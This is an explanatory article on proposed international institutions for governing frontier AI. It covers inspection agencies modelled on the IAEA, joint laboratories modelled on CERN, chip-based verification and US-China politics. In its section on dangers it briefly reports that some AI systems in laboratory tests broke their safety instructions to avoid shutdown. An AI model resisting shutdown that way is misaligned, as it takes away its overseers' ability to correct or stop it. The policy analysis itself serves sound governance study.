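# Proposed international institutions to govern frontier AI, and how China and the West could discuss them

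## What an international body for frontier AI would do

Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed international bodies to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those about to replace them. The proposals range from having scientists write reports for governments to sending inspectors into data centres or banning whole lines of research by treaty. Which proposals make sense depends partly on how developers make these models, who can make them, and how easily a finished model spreads.

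### What the technology consists of

A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and reason about science, whereas older systems mostly did one task, such as reading X-rays. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its output fits the training data. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model, so someone who steals them gets the result of the training run without paying for it.

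Training takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips, most of which sit in large data centres. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days at full speed.

Compute matters to these proposals because chips are physical goods that come from very few suppliers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that at several steps of the supply chain, a single company has 80 per cent or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and NVIDIA in the United States for chip design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,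 an NPT for AI* (2024) outlines four institutions that would each use this bottleneck by offering access to advanced chips as a key reward for joining.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. (*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.) Open weights appeal to countries that cannot train a frontier model because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company can cut off access. But while the developer of a closed model can detect and block some misuse, the United Nations panel judged that an open-weight developer has almost no ability to do so, since users can retrain the model for malicious purposes.

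### Why people want an international body

Four dangers motivate most of the proposals, and the United Nations panel covered all of them. First, a model that can find software flaws can help attackers break into critical infrastructure. In 2026, one model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Second, similar skill in biology could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. Third, people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. In laboratory tests, some systems have already broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Fourth, power could become concentrated in a few firms or governments that have the strongest AI and escape democratic accountability.

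Ho, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that national regulation may fail even inside the country that passes it, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in southern China, wrote in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that users in Nairobi, for example, can access a language model from Silicon Valley within seconds. Huang added that developers tend to move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and that companies active in several countries face conflicting rules.

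Competition makes this harder to fix. A government that restricts its own companies bears all the resulting losses in business and perhaps in military advantage, while its safety still depends on what everyone else does. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and thought this pressure might grow as the technology advanced. Three years later, the United Nations panel warned of a "race to the bottom" among corporations and countries, and suggested that quick international action on shared standards could lessen it.

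If two governments both wanted to slow down AI development, each would need to know that the other was doing so. Wasil (2024) treats verification as central in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, arguing that an agreement on advanced AI needs methods for each nation to check that the others comply. A state can do little of this alone. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing, and Ho and colleagues expected that checks would have to rest on negotiated arrangements. Governments have trouble learning what even their own countries' companies are doing. Their experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel, and most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all.

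These arguments make a stronger case for coordination than for a new world organisation. Huang argues that the structure of the problem makes such an organisation necessary. Ho and colleagues were more cautious, and thought that like-minded countries might form smaller clubs, which decide faster but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. How much frontier AI development a club would fail to cover depends on who is building the systems.

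### Who builds frontier AI now

Almost all frontier AI comes from companies in two countries. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of these models. The compute figures cover only known clusters, so a large secret cluster would change the shares.

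The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in compute. Analysts usually express it as a delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor had the highest score of any model, 368. The delay was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

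A three-month delay is in line with earlier estimates of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The delay is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the top open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put two Chinese models level with closed ones from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

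All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That could be true in either country, so outsiders don't know how far apart the strongest American and Chinese systems are. The broad picture is still clear enough to matter for membership, because a club without China would leave out a country whose public models are only months behind, and one without the United States would leave out three quarters of the computing power in the panel's count.

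### The functions, from lightest to heaviest

The usual list of functions comes from Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They identified eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building scientific consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped these functions into four model institutions, each with existing organisations to learn from, but did not argue that this grouping was the best. The table condenses their list and adds prohibition.

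| Function | A familiar body | What that body does in its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews climate research for governments |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Writes common rules for civil aviation |
| Inspecting | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons |
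| Developing AI jointly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Runs large experiments that its member states pay for together |
| Prohibiting | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Verifies that states keep to the ban on chemical weapons |
| Distributing benefits | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries |

A scientific assessment requires the least from governments, which only have to nominate experts and read the result. But it is harder to do well for AI than for the climate. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cited had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. Ho and colleagues also feared that states would press their own interests on the experts. The United Nations panel now does this work, following the IPCC's principle of informing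 policy without prescribing it. Its members said that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it, a problem that better science may not solve.

Standards are more demanding, because regulators and developers have to change what they do. ICAO's record suggests that standards can spread without sanctions. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, a state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation, and Huang attributes the standards' near-universal adoption to this openness. States also encourage adoption by barring flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggested that they could refuse AI imports in the same way. The weakness is that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while models that were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and in wide use.

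In the mildest form of inspection, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further and monitors whether countries have adopted good regulations. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would locate and visit large data centres, partly like the IAEA's safeguards. Ho and colleagues warned that more intrusive checks are harder to agree on. But when they rated the eight functions by purpose, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs got a plain "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Consensus reports and safety standards got a "no". If they are right, the lighter functions can reduce accidents and misuse without much changing the race between states.

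Proposals for joint development come in a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues, leading researchers would get compute and access to companies' models to work on safety. Companies might well refuse, since a researcher with deep access could copy the weights. The project might also draw safety staff away from the companies that build the models. In the wide version, a joint laboratory would itself work on the most advanced AI. Wasil described one such plan, the "Island" of Ian Hogarth, who was then chair of the UK's AI safety institute. Only a secure international facility would be allowed to do research on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Such a laboratory would need a ban on rivals and a way to detect them.

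The 2023 scheme does not include a ban. Its closest item is the control of inputs, for which it cites the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chip-making equipment for China. These controls make dangerous AI harder to build, while a treaty ban would forbid it outright, whoever had the chips. The ban on chemical weapons shows how far states have gone in enforcing such a treaty. The OPCW, which oversees it, can launch a challenge inspection within 12 hours of notice. But Wasil recounts that when Syria broke the chemical weapons convention, Russia's backing protected it from stricter measures in the UN Security Council.

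An international body could distribute the benefits of AI alongside any of its other functions. The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would buy or develop AI systems and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. Access could also be a reward for accepting rules. However, the most useful general-purpose systems may also be the most dangerous ones to spread, and access does little for a country without the skills and infrastructure to use them. Many governments care about this function more than any other. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

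These choices lead to five positions. Some proposals call for an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, others for a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, and others for a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. A fourth camp prefers bodies open to every state, currently the UN process and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The US government takes the fifth position, rejecting global regulation of AI and dealing with other states, including China, on its own terms.

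## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want inspectors to monitor the largest data centres and the models trained there, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. Nuclear inspection is largely bookkeeping, and it applies mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Both facts make this approach harder to apply to AI.

### How nuclear safeguards work

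The duty to accept inspections comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and Article III requires them to place all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. It also forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply there. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five open only the facilities they choose to offer for inspection.

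A state that joins signs an agreement with the agency and declares what nuclear material it has and where. Each plant then keeps accounts of what comes in and what goes out. At intervals the operator measures the stock, and the agency compares the measurement with the accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and measures 517 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. A small difference is normal, since no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated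 plutonium within about a month, because this material needs little further work before it can go into a weapon.

Inspectors visit to check that the accounts are true. They count and weigh items, take samples, and examine the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. For decades their routine access covered only what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state may accept or refuse. A state that accepts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can then visit places the state never declared, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

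If the evidence points to a violation, the case goes to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to remedy the violation, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own assistance and suspend a member's rights, but Wasil stresses that it has no power to intervene directly. The Council and individual governments decide whether to impose sanctions.

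The IAEA took forty years to gain these powers. It began work in 1957, and its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, as Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members agreed the standard terms for inspections under the NPT in the early 1970s. Access to undeclared sites came in 1997 and is still voluntary. Belfield finds this history encouraging, because the agency started with narrow powers and grew to 178 member states by 2024. The pace is also worrying for AI, because an agency founded in 2027 that matched it would agree its standard inspection rules around 2040 and gain access to undeclared sites in 2067.

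### What the AI versions would inspect

The best-known early proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would cover every project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a model and set its level of security. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

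Altman and his co-authors wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They thought tracking compute and energy use could make the plan workable. Companies would first adopt parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries would then make those parts law. The post did not name any members or a penalty for refusing an inspection.

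*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different design, an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's standards, licensing and liability rules met international requirements, and leave individual firms to that country's regulators. GovAI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the international civil aviation and maritime organisations among the plan's models. One attraction is that foreign inspectors would have less reason to enter private data centres, where they might learn trade secrets.

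States could press others to join by banning imports of any goods whose supply chains embody AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A ban could affect a carmaker that used an uncertified country's model to design an engine, as well as companies that sell AI. The threat would put heavy pressure on any exporting country. But a customs officer can't tell from the engine which model helped to design it, so enforcement would depend on paperwork along the whole supply chain. The scheme also excludes military AI.

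Belfield's International AI Agency stays closer to the original. It would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. The last task copies the IAEA's dual mandate, under which the agency spreads peaceful nuclear technology as well as policing it. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of existing work in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
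2. The institutes share data and develop common methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into agreed safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep their published promises, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps to open randomly chosen racks and see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring hardware.

Belfield's plan assumes that national regulators already do much of the oversight. In the full version, a developer would notify its government before a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP and submit a risk assessment. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres, and regulators might have to approve a model's release. When Belfield wrote in 2024, a US executive order required companies to report such runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State laws have since partly replaced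 it. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, of which only the Illinois law requires independent verification of key disclosures. An international inspector would therefore have less regulation to harmonise in the US, the most important country, than Belfield expected.

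The companion treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, corresponds to the export rule in the NPT. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would begin with a registry that tracks each chip from factory to data centre, based at first on reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and security features on the chips would follow. The restriction would affect only about one chip in 400,000. Belfield argues that stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which discusses the agreement, finds that a treaty body and a domestic regulator need substantially different things from the security features, so these features need more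 design work.

Belfield conceded that countries without access, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the agreement as they resent the NPT, which divides the world into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. China might also see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield replied that export controls had already cut China off, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. Still, Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely than one that included it, given the general antagonism, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

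In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane compared the body to the IAEA. One way to build the body would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models, with AI safety institutes abroad.

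That would create an international network of model testers, but not an inspectorate for data centres. Companies would also need a reason to submit their models. OpenAI wanted the United States to make government evaluation compulsory, whereas the Trump administration was preparing an order that emphasised voluntary review. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. Lehane raised the idea when answering a question about the summit, and did not specify how members would vote, what inspectors could see, or who would deal with a violation.

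OpenAI's later statements moved further from inspection. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Altman had asked for a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that the IAEA was now one of several models, alongside aviation safety rules and financial standards. Two weeks later, Lehane described the goal as a framework "grounded in a democratic vision for AI" and did not mention China. It is hard to see how a Chinese government could join on those terms.

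Other company heads preferred other kinds of oversight. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. According to SiliconANGLE, Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured rules like those of the US aviation regulator. So the companies broadly agree on outside testing, but not on an international inspectorate.

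### The calls of September 2026

In September 2026, the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons became prominent in UN politics, usually without a proposal for how an institution would work. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that on 16 September a candidate for UN Secretary-General urged governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the story, identifies the candidate as Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat of Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated. A-Baki, one of eight candidates, thought that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons. She called for the United States and China to agree on the technology's future but did not propose an agency.

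The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), added their support. They argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and now had to do so for AI. Üzümcü's support is notable because the OPCW is the other main model for intrusive inspections.

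On 23 September, Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman called for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both men asked for less than the inspectorate Altman had helped to propose in 2023. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the international community now had to regulate it, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure.

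Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further in November, when he told the Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks and work toward a framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named nuclear energy, along with aviation and medicine, among the technologies that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account. Political support for the comparison has grown since 2023, but the detailed plans still come from Trager and colleagues and from Belfield.

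### Plutonium, chips and weights

The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips, which resemble it in several ways, than for model weights, which hardly resemble it at all.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Hard to make; 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled equipment | Hard to make; one to three companies at many steps | Costly to create, but no limit on copies |
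| Visibility | Radiation, and traces that a swab can pick up | Large data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not | A file with no outward sign |
| Copying | Every kilogram needs new production | Every chip needs a factory | Almost free |

Chips have the advantage on scarcity. The manufacturer counts in the table are from Belfield, who argues that the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one because it is so concentrated. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who helped with the company's 2023 post, makes the same point, noting that there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. He is comparing suppliers with countries that have weapons, so Belfield's figures are the fairer test, and they support the same conclusion.

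Inspectors could find a large AI data centre more easily than they could tell what it was being used for. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a run that size for long. But an enrichment plant has few uses, whereas the same data centre can serve a hospital and train a forbidden model on the same day. Supporters hope that devices on the chips can report how the chips are being used without revealing secrets.

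A second difficulty is that AI has no stable counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium. The amount needed for a bomb depends on physics, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if efficiency improved a great deal, or if developers could spread training over many sites. A developer could also try to avoid detection by training more slowly on fewer chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP that 100,000 chips complete in twelve days would take 10,000 chips about 116 days, and an agency that watched only the largest clusters could miss the slower run. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a plant might lose a little plutonium each month, but its inspectors know what total they are looking for.

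The analogy with nuclear material fails for model weights because they can be copied. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium can make about one bomb and leaves a shortfall that the owner will find, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on as many machines as they can get and leaves the owner's files unchanged. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs. Publishing a model's weights also lets others copy and run it. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was only about three months behind the closed model it matched, so an agency that certified only frontier training runs would control access to a given level of ability for only a short time.

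Belfield replies to those who call AI intangible that the finished model may be, but making it takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. This answers the objection for training, which an agency could oversee, and security features on chips could make theft harder. But inspectors would have no control over weights that are already public. Chips still matter once a model has been released or stolen, because someone with a few machines can do less with it than someone with a large data centre. For some dangers, though, such as help with making a pathogen, a few machines may be enough.

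Critics also argue that the IAEA grew out of a shared sense of danger that does not exist for AI. As Wasil points out, the bombing of Japan had made the nuclear threat plain to everyone, while experts still dispute whether and when advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that testing will supply the evidence. Two years of testing have not brought governments together, as the US response to Amodei and Altman showed.

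### When inspectors find a violation

Wasil looked at three cases from nuclear and chemical inspections to see what happens after an agency catches a country cheating. In Iran, whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. Inspectors confirmed the violation, the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections, and other countries lifted the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which badly weakened the arrangement. A supporter of the IAEA model can reply that the inspectors did their job and that the process worked until a major power withdrew.

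The chemical weapons cases are harder to defend. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected it from stricter measures in the Security Council. Under Belfield's chip agreement, exporting countries could stop deliveries without the Council's approval. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not officially investigated by the time Wasil wrote later that year.

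Wasil still favours agreements with inspections. In this view, countries will comply only some of the time, so the aim is to gain time for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Nobody knows how long that would take, and geopolitics will partly determine whether they get 10, 30 or 50 years. Inspectors also give governments facts that they would otherwise have to get from their own spies or from each other. But the Russian case resembles AI most closely. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the known large-cluster compute between them, and both are among the five countries that the NPT exempts from full safeguards, so an IAEA for AI would have to do its most important work in the kind of country that the IAEA inspects least. Withholding chips would not help much either, since the United States leads the coalition that would withhold them and China is already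 under export controls.

Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an AI agency would need access to supply chains and data centres, as well as credibility as a neutral judge of the facts. The IAEA largely has comparable access and credibility, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings on Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. The inspectors could establish how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not tell other governments what to do about it. They also could not easily settle whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed.

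Brundage expects AI to have a similar "last mile". Inspectors may be able to track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder still. They might also miss a company switching off a safety feature to speed up automated AI research. There could be very little time to respond. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats would have time to act if it broke the rules. With AI, a critical change might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although Brundage thinks the most dangerous activities may take months.

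None of this turned Brundage against the idea. Few people want AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build, so governments might agree on a minimum set of rules and let inspectors check compliance. That would give each side some assurance that its rivals were not abandoning caution altogether. Brundage also thinks it plausible that the crisis in Iran would not have happened if the 2016 deal had survived. AI systems might become auditors fast enough to watch the last mile, if rival governments could come to trust them.

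## A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to pool money, computers and researchers in one institution, as European states have done for particle physics since the 1950s. The laboratory would study or build AI models itself, unlike an inspection agency, which would check what companies build. Some supporters hope it would replace the race between companies and countries, while others mainly want it to help Europe compete.

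### How CERN works

CERN grew out of Europe's loss of many physicists to richer American laboratories after the Second World War. Seifert recounts that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, shocked by the secrecy of research there, turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 and began to work out what a European accelerator would cost. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the documents that followed: a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in 1949, a UNESCO resolution in 1950, an agreement on a provisional council in 1952 and the founding convention of 1953, which took effect in September 1954.

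CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research. It rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in the council. The council decides most questions by simple majority, but new programmes can require approval from two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires a unanimous decision.

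CERN's members pay according to national income, but each has one vote. In 2026 Germany's share is 20.4 per cent and Estonia's 0.17 per cent, according to CERN, so Germany pays about 120 times as much. Large contributors have some protection in the Finance Committee, which votes before the council. For example, CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) needed the support of members providing 51 per cent of contributions in the committee, but only a majority of states in the council.

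Much of CERN's model works because discovering a new particle gives no country a weapon or a product. CERN can publish everything because its members lose nothing when a rival reads it, while publishing the weights of a frontier model would make it available to every government and criminal group. Germany can accept being outvoted on an accelerator, but the United States is unlikely to let small states outvote it on a system that might affect the military balance. CERN's convention also lets members withhold any information if they think releasing it would harm their security. This exception is minor in particle physics, but in AI it could cover most of what the other members wanted to know. An AI laboratory could more easily copy CERN's practice of sharing expensive machines and charging members according to national income, although if it earned money it would also have to divide the profits.

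CERN also builds slowly. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on its largest accelerator, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Its council of 25 member states hopes to decide on the next one by 2028 (Nikhef, *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, 2026). An AI laboratory could grow faster because chips and servers are modular.

### Four projects under one name

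The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, carries a summary of the catalogue in its comments, which lists four different aims:

- **A public rival to commercial laboratories.** Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, hopes for a "beacon" that would attract talent from all over the world and give researchers an alternative to large technology companies.
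- **A safety institute.** Researchers would test companies' models and study how to make them safe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that the world will at some point need "a CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work that people do.)
- **A European computing facility.** CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, from a network of European AI researchers, has called since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the group behind the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, told Science|Business that expanding existing centres would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch.
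- **A single project to build the most advanced AI.** Governments and companies would merge their efforts and stop large training runs elsewhere.

The first three can start without anyone else changing what they do, but the fourth achieves its purpose only if rivals stop or fall far behind, so it needs much wider agreement.

A safety institute would be the easiest to found, but it would depend on others for the models it studies. Ho and colleagues doubted that companies would give such a project enough access. Chatham House adds that an institute without its own frontier models might struggle to recruit, because its researchers would lag behind the field. The problem is less serious for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may not require the newest systems.

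### A European design

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 superchips. Networking, buildings and cooling would take another €11.5 billion, and 3,000 staff would cost €4.5 billion, at an average of €500,000 a year each. Energy and operations would account for the rest.

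The yearly cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay now. But in 2024 Microsoft was already spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres, enough to exceed the laboratory's three-year budget in about six months. The report therefore recommended 3 to 10 research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, rather than trying to beat American companies by using the same methods.

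*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory would run. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to fundamental research. Some programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, while in-house teams would do sensitive work in secure buildings. As its models became more capable, the laboratory would move from publishing the weights to licensing them to vetted firms, and finally to keeping the most dangerous models closed.

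Each member country would appoint one political representative to a board, with votes partly weighted by investment and a supermajority required for major decisions. The board would choose an executive director, who would run daily business without political interference. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on whether to scale up or release a model. Petropoulos and colleagues preferred politicians to scientists on the main board because AI had already become political, and a board that only appeared neutral would invite covert influence.

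The EU and its close partners, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, would found the laboratory. Other countries could join as partial members, with access to less sensitive work but no vote. Companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments could lose access even if they came from a full member state. The plan does not discuss Chinese membership, but these rules would almost certainly keep China out of the secure tier.

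To avoid years of treaty negotiations, Petropoulos and colleagues suggested a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private body under EU law. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, took this form and was running ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC struggled to hire. It added only 21 people in 2023, for a total of 36, and blamed a shortage of specialists and administrative staff. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute part of the problem to restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself, but better rules alone would not be enough to grow from 36 people to 3,000.

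Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that idea. The 2024 report's aim was to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026.

### A single project led by the United States

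Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a much more ambitious project, which would build AGI and then superintelligence. The research group calls the plan a work in progress. Forethought defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

Forethought's draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with a majority. A small group quickly reached an interim agreement, and other countries joined later. The draft treaty would also be interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

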